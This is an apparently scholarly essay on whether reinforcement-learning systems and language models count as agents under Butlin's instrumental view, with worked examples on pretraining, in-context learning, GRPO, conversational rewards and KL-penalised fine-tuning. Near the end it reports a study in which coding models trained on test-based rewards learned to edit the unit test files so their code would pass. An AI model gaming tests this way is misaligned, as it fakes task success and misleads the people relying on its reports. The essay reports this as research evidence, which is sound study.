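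The more permissive reading fits the reason for the view better. On this view, an output is an action when the system produces it because such outputs contributed to later results, and training on whole-episode scores can make this true. Such training assigns credit less precisely, since it reinforces a useless habit whenever the habit occurs in a variant that did well for other reasons. But this only makes learning less efficient, and the effect should average out over many variants and rounds.

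If we accept this reading, natural selection may also be sensitive to instrumental value, because reproductive success is also a score for a whole run. Ants that inherit a tendency to build nests leave more descendants partly because of what the nests later make possible. Only the learning requirement would then keep purely instinctive ants from being agents. We would have to apply the same requirement to computer programs. Qiu and colleagues repeatedly modified one model, which looks like learning. Other evolutionary methods keep a population of networks, discard the poor ones and recombine the good ones, which looks more like natural selection. It would be strange if two game-playing networks differed in agency because engineers had bred one from a population and repeatedly modified the other.

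Butlin may not be committed to that result. Butlin introduces the same paper's thesis by saying that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection, which is broader than the learning that the instrumental view demands. If selection counts, both networks qualify and the ants are much easier to accept. Excluding the scarlet gilia would then require a further argument, since evolution may also have favoured its colour change for later results.

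### How a whole system gets a goal

Training preserved some weights in both AlexNet and DQN because of their effects, so parts of both systems have functions. In DQN, for instance, some group of weights might have the function of detecting the ball in a game. For Butlin, a goal belongs to the whole system, because only the whole system goes through an episode, producing a sequence of outputs, meeting the consequences and receiving the reward.

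Training gives a system a goal when the feedback includes both a reward and the next input, and the training process uses information about how these are related to make changes that tend to increase reward. We can then explain an output by its contribution to the total reward for an episode. In the small environment, the system chooses a2 because choices like that have led to more reward, and getting more reward is its goal. DQN might pursue its goal badly even if a layer of its network worked perfectly.

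On this account, choosing a3 in s1 after enough training is a mistake even though it earns a point, because it gives up the chance of 10. AlexNet can't make this kind of mistake, because later pictures have no bearing on its labels. A thermostat can't either, because nothing in its history makes it right to let the room get cold now to make it warmer later.

But appealing to goals can't do much to prove the instrumental view, because Butlin intends the accounts of goals and agency to be equivalent, so that all and only agents have goals in this sense. AlexNet's lack of a goal is therefore not an independent reason to deny that it is an agent. To add support, the account of goals has to identify a standard of success that we would recognise without it, and the mistake of choosing a3 is some evidence that it does.

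Butlin also suggests that the account would gain support if it implied that most animals are agents, while most other organisms, populations and parts of organisms are not. In the 2022 paper, Butlin leaves that check for later work. The inherited behaviour of insects would be a hard part of it.

### Action for reasons

A system can have a goal in this sense without having it in mind. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which depends on expecting a result, from habits, which can continue after the result has lost its value. Butlin's account of goals covers both kinds of behaviour. A 2023 paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a more demanding kind of agency. In it, Butlin argues that systems that use models of the environment to search forwards are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons.

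A change to the small environment shows what forward search adds. Suppose the reward for a4 drops from 10 to 0, and the system learns this from several episodes that start in s2, so it never passes through s1. A Q-learning system reduces its estimate for a4 towards 0, but its estimate for a2 stays at 2.25, because that estimate changes only when the system takes a2. If we now put the system in s1, it chooses a2, even though it has already learned in s2 that the reward is gone. It would have to take a2 twice more before its estimate fell to about 0.56, below the 0.75 for a3.

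A system with a model doesn't need this repetition. Once it has recorded that a4 yields no reward, it can search ahead from s1, find that the route through a2 leads to no reward, and take a3 on the first attempt. It chooses by predicting what will follow now, whereas the Q-learning system chose a2 because of what had followed in the past. The model-based system's prediction therefore plays something like the role of a person's reason for acting. If a person walking to a shop to buy bread hears that it has closed, we expect them to turn back, and if they didn't, we would doubt that bread was their reason for going.

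On Butlin's account, a minimal agent need not act for reasons. DQN counts as an agent even though it does no forward search. Forward search alone would not make a system an agent either, since a planner with a supplied model can do it. If its programmer corrected the model, the planner would adjust to the missing reward as quickly as R-Max, but the instrumental view implies that it still wouldn't be acting at all. This is perhaps the least comfortable consequence of putting the learning requirement first, because the system that looks most like it has a reason fails the test, while one that only repeats previously rewarded actions can pass.

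### The later wording

Butlin returned to the criterion in *The Agency in Language Agents* (2024), which concerns language models joined to software that lets them interact with an environment. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, it isn't obvious that these systems are agents, since they select their outputs by querying language models. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides on Sorbonne University's teaching site, presents the revised criterion. An entity is an agent if and only if it can produce outputs that we can explain by its sensitivity to instrumental value. A system is sensitive in this way if it "modifies itself" in light of information about goals, and the changes make it more likely to choose outputs that serve those goals over several steps of interaction.

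According to the slides, this wording rules out three things. The first is a system that only learns which output goes with which input, such as an image classifier. The second is a system whose useful behaviour comes entirely from its designer's knowledge, such as the maze robot. The third is a single lucky change, because the modifications have to reflect a systematic capacity to learn. The original view already excluded the last case by requiring the process to function to promote feedback, but the new wording makes this easier to see.

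Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, summarise the later view slightly differently, saying that an agent can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. On their summary, a Q-learning program that nobody has run yet might already be an agent, because it can learn. On the original view, it is not yet an agent, because none of its outputs have resulted from the right kind of learning, and it becomes one only gradually during training. The wording in the slides could fit either version, depending on what "capable" means.

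Whether a system "modifies itself" depends on where we draw its boundary. In most machine learning, a separate training program changes the network's weights. If the system is only the network, then DQN doesn't modify itself, and the revised criterion would exclude the example that motivated the original one. To include DQN, we have to either count the training program as part of the system or read "modifies itself" loosely enough to include being changed by training. This is an example of the dependence on boundaries that Abel and colleagues described. It affects evolution strategies even more, because the program that creates and compares the variants produces all the improvement.

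The biggest change is that information about goals replaces a specific form of feedback. In the 2022 paper, the examples of such feedback were numerical rewards, which changed stored values, models or weights. Information about a goal could also be a sentence stating what the system should achieve, or a note recording that an earlier attempt failed. A system might then modify itself by adding the note to its memory, without changing any weights, provided that this systematically made its later outputs serve the goal better.

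## Are language models trained only to predict text agents?

The instrumental view seems to imply that pretrained language models are not agents, because they learn from correct answers, as AlexNet does. But people usually have a language model write, and each word it writes becomes part of its next input, whereas AlexNet's labels are never fed back to it. So we need to ask whether training on existing text could teach a model to exploit the effects of its own words.

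### What the training rewards

For a text of n tokens, pretraining lowers this loss:

L = −Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), summed over every position i from 1 to n

This is the penalty from the panda example, applied to each token in turn. When the model predicts the sixth token, its input includes the fifth token of the existing text, whatever the model predicted for it, so the model's predictions never change its later inputs.

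Suppose that in the training text word A follows a certain phrase 60% of the time and word B follows it 40% of the time. After A, any of eight words may come next with equal probability, so even a perfect predictor has an average loss of ln 8, or about 2.08. After B, the same word always comes next, so a perfect predictor has no loss at all. If the model gives A a probability of q, its expected loss over the two words is at best:

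−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) + 0.6 × 2.08

The last term is the loss on the hard text after A, which doesn't depend on q. The total loss is therefore lowest when q is 0.6, at about 1.92. Lowering q to 0.1 to avoid the hard text would raise the total to about 2.67. The model would predict the first word worse without reducing the later loss, because the text would still continue with A 60% of the time.

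If the penalty for the first word stayed the same but the model's own choice decided which text follows, the last term would become q × 2.08, and the best value of q would fall to about 0.23. If only the later word counted, the best value would be 0. A system that chose its first word to improve its later accuracy would therefore favour B, but pretraining teaches a 60/40 split.

The example counts against the view that a pretrained model has the goal, in Butlin's sense, of predicting text accurately. When the model writes its own text, it will still choose A about 60% of the time, even though B would make its next prediction trivial. This is not a mistake by the standard set in training. Accurate prediction is the model's function, as labelling pictures is AlexNet's.

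### The argument against agency

Butlin applied the instrumental view to pretrained models in 2022, with GPT-3 and Google's PaLM as examples. He argued that a system can produce one output for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its inputs during training and it has some way to evaluate sequences of outputs. Pretraining provides neither. The model's outputs don't affect which passages the training program selects, whether it picks them at random or works through the corpus in order.

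The loss for a whole passage is the sum of the penalties for the model's predictions about one fixed text. One could object that this sum evaluates a sequence, but it doesn't compare two texts that the model might have written. A system would need that comparison to learn that one opening leads somewhere better than another.

Butlin thinks the way people use these models obscures the point. A model that extends a prompt by several hundred words takes its own output as input, so an ability to plan ahead would be useful. But training fixed the model's weights before it was ever in that situation, and took no account of it. The same was true of the rigged version of AlexNet, in which answering "panda" led to easier pictures.

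A pretrained model's text can still look planned. A mystery writer plants a clue in the first chapter to set up the ending, and a model trained on enough mysteries may also include early clues. On the instrumental view, the writer includes the clue because of its value to the story, while the model includes one because mysteries tend to have clues at that point.

The LessWrong forum post *instrumentality makes agents agenty* makes a similar argument about "simulators", a forum term for models that continue whatever text or character their input presents. It argues that these models aren't learning to take actions that would make their later predictions more likely to be correct. Like the model in the 60/40 example, they are insensitive to the consequences of their outputs. The post therefore objects to treating every trained system as something that maximises a utility function, a numerical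 measure of how good each outcome is. If a text predictor did that, we might expect it to steer towards predictable text. According to the post, "the action is the goal" for a simulator, whereas agents seem like agents because they take intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves.

Both arguments find that predictors lack instrumentality, but *instrumentality makes agents agenty* treats it as something systems can have to different degrees, while Butlin uses it to separate agents from non-agents. The arguments also differ in how much they need to prove. Someone worried about safety wants to know whether a predictor will ever steer its text, so it isn't enough to show that training doesn't reward steering, because a model might acquire the tendency by accident. Such an accident wouldn't matter for the instrumental view, since a model that happened to favour easy-to-predict text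 would not have learned to do so from what such text leads to.

### Beam search

Software can add something like foresight to a model that has none. Suppose a translation system gives "The" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of a sentence and "A" a probability of 0.4. The most likely way to finish the sentence has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.6 after "A", so the whole sentences have probabilities of 0.15 and 0.24. A program that always picks the most likely next word will start with "The" and produce the less likely sentence. Beam search extends several partial sentences at once and compares their probabilities, so here it would produce the sentence beginning with "A".

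This looks a lot like climbing the ladder instead of taking the coin, since the program passes over the better first word for the sake of the words that follow. Butlin denies that beam search is enough for agency, however, because the translation system's output is the whole sentence, and the system doesn't choose that sentence for its effects on future inputs.

If we counted each word as a separate output, beam search would resemble R-Max, which also looks ahead through a learned model and takes the first step of the best sequence. For translation, though, Butlin seems right to count the whole sequence of words as one output, because the program doesn't settle on any word until it has finished comparing sequences, and no new input arrives between the first word and the last. Beam search also involves no reward. It uses only the system's own estimates of which sentences are likely, whereas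 R-Max looks ahead to rewards of a kind that its environment has given it before.

Butlin allows that a pretrained model might learn to do something similar internally, choosing its next word partly by considering which words could follow. But if this served only to make the next word more likely to be right, it would be a method of prediction rather than agency.

By contrast, Butlin describes a hypothetical chatbot that would qualify as an agent. It uses a model trained on human dialogue to predict how a user would respond to each possible reply, evaluates the states the conversation might reach, and picks its reply accordingly. Pretraining could supply the predictions, and Butlin thinks transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, are especially well suited to learning them. But a model that only predicts has no basis for preferring one future conversation to another.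 For example, it can estimate that a rude reply will probably end the conversation, but that estimate doesn't count for or against the reply.

### Do models prepare for later words?

Pretraining can adjust what a transformer computes at one position in a text to improve its predictions beyond the next token. The transformer stores internal results at each position and can read them when it processes later positions. An error at a later position can therefore change the weights that produced the earlier results.

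Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separated this effect from ordinary next-token learning. Write θᵢ for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓⱼ for the expected loss at position j. The gradient, which tells the training program how to change the weights, is a double sum:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ, for all j ≥ i

The terms in which j is greater than i adjust the model's computation at one position to improve a later prediction. Wu and colleagues use "pre-caching" to mean computing something that is irrelevant to the present prediction but useful later. Their rival explanation, "breadcrumbs", is that the model computes only what helps the present prediction, and this turns out to help later ones too.

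To tell these apart, they trained some models "myopically", by deleting the gradient terms that carry later losses back to earlier positions. They first used an artificial task that rewards preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers and, at unpredictable moments, must output a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten. It does best if it calculates and stores each sine when the number arrives, before the sine is needed. When the model had to output the sum 30% of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.003. Myopic training reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

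The difference was much smaller on ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million weights, on 4.6 million short passages. The loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the myopic model gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower on average. A model that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit from earlier text came from breadcrumbs. But pre-caching mattered more when they trained larger models, with up to 2.8 billion weights.

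Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that useful information can also appear early because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. A calculation it learns to do at position 50 may therefore also happen at position 10, which they call circuit sharing. They tested this on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, looking at squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing helped the network represent these squares, and circuit sharing seems to have contributed more. So finding information in a model that is useful for later predictions doesn't show that training put it there to help with them.

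Pre-caching shows that later losses can shape earlier computation. But the instrumental view requires interaction with an environment, and what a model stores at position 10 during pretraining doesn't change the text that arrives at position 11. Someone could argue that pretraining is still sensitive to instrumental value if we treat the computation at a single position as the system. Its stored results would then be outputs, which later positions would receive as inputs, and the total loss would be the score for the episode. By the same reasoning, though, AlexNet's first layer would be an agent, because training shapes what that layer detects according to how much it helps the layers after it. In both cases, one part of a system is passing something to another part, not interacting with an environment.

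### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence of planning concerns words that a model writes itself. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". According to the summary in *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and its internal activity already included a component for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it began the second. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed that component, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing some of the words before the rhyme as well.

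Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through fine-tuning as well as pretraining, so this result can't isolate the effect of pretraining. Maar and colleagues come closer to isolating it. They tested 23 openly available models with between 1 billion and 32 billion weights. For nearly all of the model families and sizes, they could compare a pretrained version with one fine-tuned to follow instructions. In their terms, a model plans forward when it represents a later word in advance, and plans backward when that representation affects the words in between.

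They mainly used steering. They measured a model's average internal activity at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted it from the average for lines with another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at the end of the first line while the model wrote the second. For example, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with a line ending in "sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote that the bird was soaring "bathed in a golden light". To check that the words before the rhyme had changed to suit it, they removed the first line and the final word and had the model fill in the ending again. It produced the planned rhyme more often than chance, although its input no longer included a line to rhyme with.

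They found the same effect in answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark made the model more likely to write "a" and less likely to write "an", before it reached the noun. Fine-tuned versions generally planned more strongly than pretrained ones, but the pretrained ones planned too, so fine-tuning can't be the only source of the ability.

Other results are less uniform. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found forward planning of rhymes in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion weights, but little backward planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple programs called probes to read the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity, either at the line break or at the first word of the new line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, the advantage of probing at the line break rose with size, from 0.11 at 1 billion weights to 0.38 at 27 billion.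 In the Qwen and Llama families, only the largest models had a clear advantage. The results of Maar and colleagues are harder for Butlin to explain than these probe results, because steering shows that a model uses the information, while a probe shows only that it is present.

If a model writes "like a starving" because "rabbit" is coming, then it seems to choose some words for what they lead to. But an ordinary predictor would also benefit from working out the rhyme first. Suppose that, given the first line, 70% of second lines end in "rabbit" and 30% end in "habit". After "His hunger was", the next word is "like" in 80% of the rabbit lines and 10% of the habit lines. The probability of "like" is then:

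0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

The model estimates how the line will end as a step in predicting the next word, so next-token training rewards that estimate immediately. The trained model gives "like" a probability of 59% because "like" comes next that often. It would not raise that probability just because lines ending in "rabbit" are easier to finish.

The steering experiments show that the plan causes the word. But on the instrumental view, it also matters why the model connects this plan with this word. Pretraining built the connection because lines that end in "rabbit" tend to contain such words, not because writing them had enabled the model to reach "rabbit". *Agency as a functional kind* proposes that agency consists in modelling the outcomes of one's actions. Someone who accepts that account could give planned rhymes more weight, since it doesn't depend on how the model acquired its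 plans.

A better test would look for the preference missing from the 60/40 example, since planning rhymes doesn't imply that a model has it. We could give a pretrained model phrases with two common continuations, one leading to predictable text and the other to unpredictable text, and check whether it chooses the first more often than that continuation follows the phrase in the training data.

### Learning within the input

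All of this concerns the training of a model's weights. A pretrained model can also change its behaviour in response to its input. This is called in-context learning, and it raises a more serious difficulty for the 2022 argument.

A language model could play a text version of the game with the coin and the ladder, with a record of two earlier rounds in its input. In one round, the player took the coin and finished with 10 points. In the other, the player climbed the ladder, got nothing at first, and then found 100 points. A third round begins, and the model writes that the player climbs. If it would have written "takes the coin" had the record shown that the ladder led to an empty room, then the recorded result of climbing explains its choice. The model's choices also affect its inputs here, because the game responds to each move.

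Language models respond to rewards in their input. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) tested them on three learning tasks adapted from human psychology. The models learned more from better-than-expected outcomes than from worse-than-expected ones. For instance, a learner that expects 5 points might raise its estimate to 6.2 after receiving 8, but lower it only to 4.4 after receiving 2. The asymmetry reversed when the models learned about the results of options they hadn't chosen, and it disappeared when the task didn't imply that anyone was choosing.

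But the instrumental view requires more than learning from reward. Psychologists call these tasks "instrumental" because a response earns a reward, and a bandit learner can learn which response does. To count as an agent on this view, a model must connect a reward with an earlier choice that only made the reward possible, as the player in the ladder game must.

Algorithm distillation comes closer. Laskin and colleagues recorded the whole learning history of reinforcement learning systems, from early failures to later success, and trained a transformer to predict the recorded actions. This is supervised learning, and the transformer's outputs don't affect its inputs during training. But Butlin notes in the slides *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that the resulting transformer can link rewards with earlier observations and actions, and that this affects what it does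 next.

This case suggests that the 2022 argument is too strict in requiring training in which a system's outputs affect its inputs. The transformer had no such training, yet it seems to learn from the results of its own outputs once it is running. It has copied a way of learning, not just an agent's finished policy. If the ladder leads to 100 points in a new game, no recorded history contains that fact, so the transformer has to discover it by climbing.

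Whether the transformer meets the original criterion depends on the phrase "functions to promote a specific form of feedback". A defender of Butlin could say that its in-context learning functions only to predict recorded actions. However, this learning also seems to have the function of promoting reward, because engineers chose histories in which reward went up so that a system that continued the pattern would earn more reward.

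A model that has learned from ordinary text is a less clear case. Its training data describe people who learn from their mistakes, but also gamblers who keep betting on a losing horse. Suppose the input describes our player as someone who never learns and always grabs the nearest coin. A good predictor should then write that the player takes the coin again, however many points are at the top of the ladder. The model has used the record to predict what the player will do, and whether the predicted move earns more points depends on what kind of player the input describes.

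Animal learning has an ulterior function too. Birds learn from food rewards because this helped their ancestors to reproduce, but that doesn't lead us to deny that their learning is directed at food. One might object that, likewise, pretrained models' learning can be directed at rewards even if they learn from rewards because this helped them to predict text. The two cases seem to differ in how reliably getting rewards serves the ulterior function. Getting more food generally helped birds to reproduce, so evolution favoured learning that gets more food. Choosing the more rewarding option helps a model to predict text only when the text is about somebody who would choose it.

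This may be why Butlin reportedly became less definite about the simplest chatbots. According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's 2024 paper treats a chatbot without fine-tuning as a borderline case, depending on whether its in-context learning is systematic enough. That makes sense given the later wording of the criterion, under which a system must modify itself in light of information about goals. A chatbot's growing conversation might count as such a modification, even though its weights stay the same. But if the modification serves the goal only when the conversation resembles a story about a successful learner, the chatbot has little capacity to learn.

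Researchers could test how systematically a model's choices follow rewards by presenting the same multi-step game as a school exercise, a diary and a transcript of a bad player. Some variation wouldn't rule out agency, since Schubert and colleagues note that framing also affects how humans learn. But if the model's choices followed the rewards under only a few framings, it would be hard to credit the model with more than predicting what a certain kind of player would do.

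If a pretrained chatbot did pass, it is not obvious what the agent would be. The learning exists only in the text of one conversation and disappears when that conversation ends. On the original view, a system becomes an agent only gradually, so the chatbot would begin every conversation as a non-agent and might become an agent partway through. At the same time, the same weights could be producing another conversation in which no agent had developed.

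## Does reinforcement learning turn a language model into an agent?

Butlin thinks that to choose words for the sake of later ones, a system needs training in which its outputs affect its inputs, and a way to evaluate sequences of outputs. A pretrained model lacks both, and reinforcement learning seems to supply them. The model writes its own text during training, and a reward measures how good the result was. Butlin mentioned this kind of fine-tuning in 2022 without saying whether it produces an agent. By 2024, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's answer for chatbots like ChatGPT was a qualified yes. Their training makes them sensitive to instrumental value from token to token, but it rewards replies to single prompts rather than whole conversations.

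The qualification matters because the instrumental view is about outputs, and it isn't obvious what counts as one output of a chatbot. It could be a token, a whole reply or a turn in a longer exchange, and the verdict depends on which of these we choose.

### Replies and tokens

To make InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank several replies to the same prompt and trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict their rankings. InstructGPT then wrote replies to stored prompts, the reward model scored each reply, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT's weights to raise the scores. InstructGPT's replies had no effect on the next prompt, so Ouyang and colleagues described the set-up as a bandit environment. If a whole reply counts as one output, InstructGPT is like the program that learns which headline to show, and it fails the criterion because its outputs never affect its later inputs.

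But InstructGPT writes its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. Unlike the translation system with beam search, a chatbot normally fixes each token before generating the next. So we can treat each token as an output and ask whether training on the reward leads the model to choose early tokens for what they lead to.

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses some version of the policy gradient, a rule for changing the weights in the direction that raises expected reward. For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the rule is:

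∇J = E[A × Σₜ ∇ ln π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

J is the expected reward, and E is an average over replies that the model writes. π is the probability the model gives each token, given the preceding text. A, the advantage, measures how much better a reply did than expected. The update makes every token in the reply more likely in its context if A is positive, and less likely if A is negative.

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a popular way to calculate the advantage in 2024, called group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the training program compares them with each other:

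Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four sampled answers to a maths problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the opening words of the first answer get +1 and any correct steps in the second get −1.

Early tokens therefore get credit for what comes after them. Suppose the model begins 30% of its answers with "Working:" and 70% with "Answer:". It gets the problem right 80% of the time after "Working:" and 20% of the time after "Answer:", so its average reward is 0.38. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.42 for "Working:" and −0.18 for "Answer:". Neither word earns reward by itself, but the update tends to make "Working:" more likely because correct answers follow it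 more often. If writing out the working didn't help, both average advantages would be zero and the update would not change the split on average. Pretraining on text with a 30/70 split would teach the model that split whether or not the working helped.

Training a model on text it writes doesn't necessarily teach it to steer that text. A comment on *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, a forum post, describes a training method in which a model writes nine tokens, a person supplies the tenth, and the model learns to predict the person's choice. According to the comment, the engineers must choose the gradient carefully to avoid teaching the model to write nine tokens that make the tenth easy to predict. A carefully chosen gradient doesn't train the model to steer its text. If the loss on the tenth token could also change how the model chose the first nine, the model would learn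 to prefer predictable text, which pretraining doesn't teach it to do.

Policy-gradient training lets later results change earlier choices, but it assigns credit crudely. Dwarkesh Patel noted in his introduction to the interview *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) that the simplest version has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learns much faster because it searches ahead at every turn and finds a better move to learn from. But Butlin already accepts Monte Carlo control, which also learns from total reward, so crude credit assignment shouldn't disqualify a language model.

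The same training can be described as a bandit problem, in which each reply is one action, or as a sequence of decisions, in which each token is an action. The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, so a program that treats each reply as one action will make the same changes to the weights as a program that treats each token as an action and gives every token the reply's advantage. It would be odd if the chatbot were an agent under one description and not under the other.

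The instrumental view seems to resolve this because it requires an agent to produce only some of its outputs as a result of the right kind of learning. It is therefore enough if the tokens qualify, even though the replies don't. Not every bandit learner qualifies this way. The headline program picks a ready-made headline in one step, so it has no smaller outputs with new inputs between them. A robot that plays slot machines does have smaller outputs, since it reaches for a lever, grips it and pulls. It should qualify if it learned to reach because reaching let it grip, but the movements don't count if engineers programmed them.

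The same reasoning helps distinguish the bird that learned to eat red pellets from a bandit learner, which it seemed to resemble. Walking towards a pellet changes what the bird sees. If the bird learned to approach red pellets because this put it in a position to eat them, it learned to do something for its instrumental value.

### Can a model's own text be its environment?

The instrumental view also requires interaction with an environment. When a chatbot writes a reply without using tools, the only change is that the text gains just one token at a time, and nobody responds until the reply is finished. One could object that the model is interacting only with itself. The same objection was the reason for denying that a single position in a transformer becomes an agent by storing results for later positions.

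The predictability of the change is not the problem. Moves in a sliding-tile puzzle also have predictable effects, but the player still has to learn which moves lead towards the solution. Likewise, writing "Working:" trivially adds that word to the text, but it isn't trivial that doing so tends to lead to a correct answer.

A more serious worry is that what a token leads to depends on the model's own habits. Opening with "Working:" helps only if the model goes on to calculate well. But the value of other agents' actions also depends on what they do next. In the game with the coin and the ladder, climbing is worthless to a player who always falls off at the top, and DQN's estimates depend on how DQN will play later. What a token leads to also depends on facts outside the model, since arithmetic determines which calculations reach the right answer.

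Unlike stored results, tokens also leave the network. Software picks each one using the model's probabilities, and it could delete or replace a token before running the model again. The model would then continue from the altered text. The text is therefore more like notes on paper than a signal between two layers of AlexNet.

So a chatbot with this training seems only just to qualify as an agent, and what it has learned to do is very limited. The result looks stranger for reasoning models, which write long passages that users may never see before they answer. On the token-level argument, each token in those passages could be an action, though it is more natural to call the passages thinking. Thinking can also be action, since doing a sum in your head is something you do. But a finished reply won't be enough evidence for anyone who thinks an agent must affect something other than its own train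 of thought.

### Conversations

A user's answer comes from outside the model, so a conversation is an environment. Whether training teaches the model to take advantage of this depends on the reward.

A user might ask a chatbot to plan a trip to Georgia without saying whether they mean the country or the US state. The chatbot can ask, or it can guess. Raters who see only the first reply prefer the guess because it at least contains a plan, but the conversations end better when the chatbot asks first.

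| First reply | Immediate rating | Value of the final result | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clarifying question | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Guess | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The chatbot learns to guess if it is trained on the immediate ratings, and to ask if it is trained on the final result or the sum. If a discount factor γ reduces the later reward, asking is worth 0.3 + 0.9γ and guessing is worth 0.6 + 0.5γ, so the chatbot learns to ask only if γ is above 0.75. Training on the immediate ratings is not sensitive to what questions make possible, however many conversations the chatbot goes on to have.

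Raters could correct for this by giving the question 0.8 because they expect it to lead to a better plan. The chatbot would then learn to ask. However, the raters would be the ones who foresaw the better plan, and the chatbot would learn only that questions get high ratings. In choosing each conversational turn, it would resemble the maze robot, whose programmer knew where each path led.

*CollabLLM* (2025), by Shirley Wu and colleagues, instead rewarded a chatbot's replies according to how the conversation went afterwards. For each possible reply, another language model played the user to simulate how the conversation could continue. The simulated conversations were scored on whether they achieved the user's aim, how much text they took and how well the chatbot engaged the user, and the average score became the reward for the reply. In tests on writing documents, coding and mathematics,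 the method improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the baselines and interactivity, as judged by language models, by 46.3%. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%.

Like the far-sighted raters' scores, each reply's score here takes the future into account. But this score comes from running conversations forward and recording how they went, much as Monte Carlo control records what followed each action. If clarifying questions stopped helping the simulated user, their reward would fall even if everybody still thought well of them. So this training should qualify at the level of turns, although it directly teaches only how to deal with a simulated user.

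### Long tasks with tools

Developers of leading models now use reinforcement learning on tasks that take many steps. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model both how and when to use tools. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 describes training on more than 1,800 artificial environments and 85,000 prompts, with tasks that include coding and searching for information. In such training, a model may read a file, run a program, get an error message and change the code before it receives any reward. The error message comes from outside the model and depends on what the model did earlier.

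Some of the clearest examples come from training that went wrong. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. The training rewarded solutions that passed unit tests (small programs that check whether code works), regardless of how the models reached them. Both models learned to edit the test files. Editing a test file doesn't solve the task or bring any immediate reward, and it leads to reward only because the altered tests pass later.

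This has the same structure as climbing the ladder to reach the room with 100 points. The model's output changes a file, the changed file affects what happens next, and training reinforces the output because of the eventual reward. On the instrumental view, this training clearly turns the model into an agent, even if we don't treat every token as an action or the model's own text as an environment.

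### Reward training as Bayesian inference

A mathematical result might seem to show that models with this training are still only predicting text. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, partly to keep the model from finding strange text that happens to score well. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed the combined objective:

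J = E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for a reply y, π is the model in training and π₀ is the original model. The KL divergence measures how far π's probabilities have moved from π₀'s, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible distribution of replies is:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in light of evidence. The original model's probability for a reply serves as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues showed that J equals β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*), so raising the penalised reward is the same as bringing the model closer to π*.

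For example, suppose the original model gives reply A a probability of 0.8 and reply B a probability of 0.2, and A earns a reward of 0 while B earns 1. If β is 1, the ideal model gives B a probability of about 0.40. If β is 0.25, B gets about 0.93. With no penalty, the ideal model always writes B, the highest-scoring reply. The penalty therefore keeps some of the original model's variety.

Someone could conclude that the fine-tuned model is still a predictor, which has merely moved from predicting text to predicting text that would score well. But we can also work out what the ideal distribution implies for a single token:

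π*(yₜ | earlier text) ∝ π₀(yₜ | earlier text) × E₀[exp(r/β)]

E₀ averages over the ways the original model would continue after that token. In the maths example, with β equal to 1, this factor is about 2.37 for "Working:" and 1.34 for "Answer:". The ideal model therefore raises the probability of "Working:" from 30% to about 43%. If β is 0.25, the probability rises to about 62%. The increase depends entirely on the results that tend to follow the token, so the posterior gives tokens more probability because of their instrumental value. The Bayesian description is compatible with the claim that the model learns to choose tokens for their later results.

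The result also describes only the distribution that training aims at, whereas the instrumental view is about how a system gets there. Engineers could approach the same distribution by collecting many replies, keeping more of the high-scoring ones and training a model to copy them. Whether that model would be an agent is a separate question. Reinforcement learning tries out the model's own outputs and changes the model according to their scores, even when we can calculate in advance the distribution it should reach.

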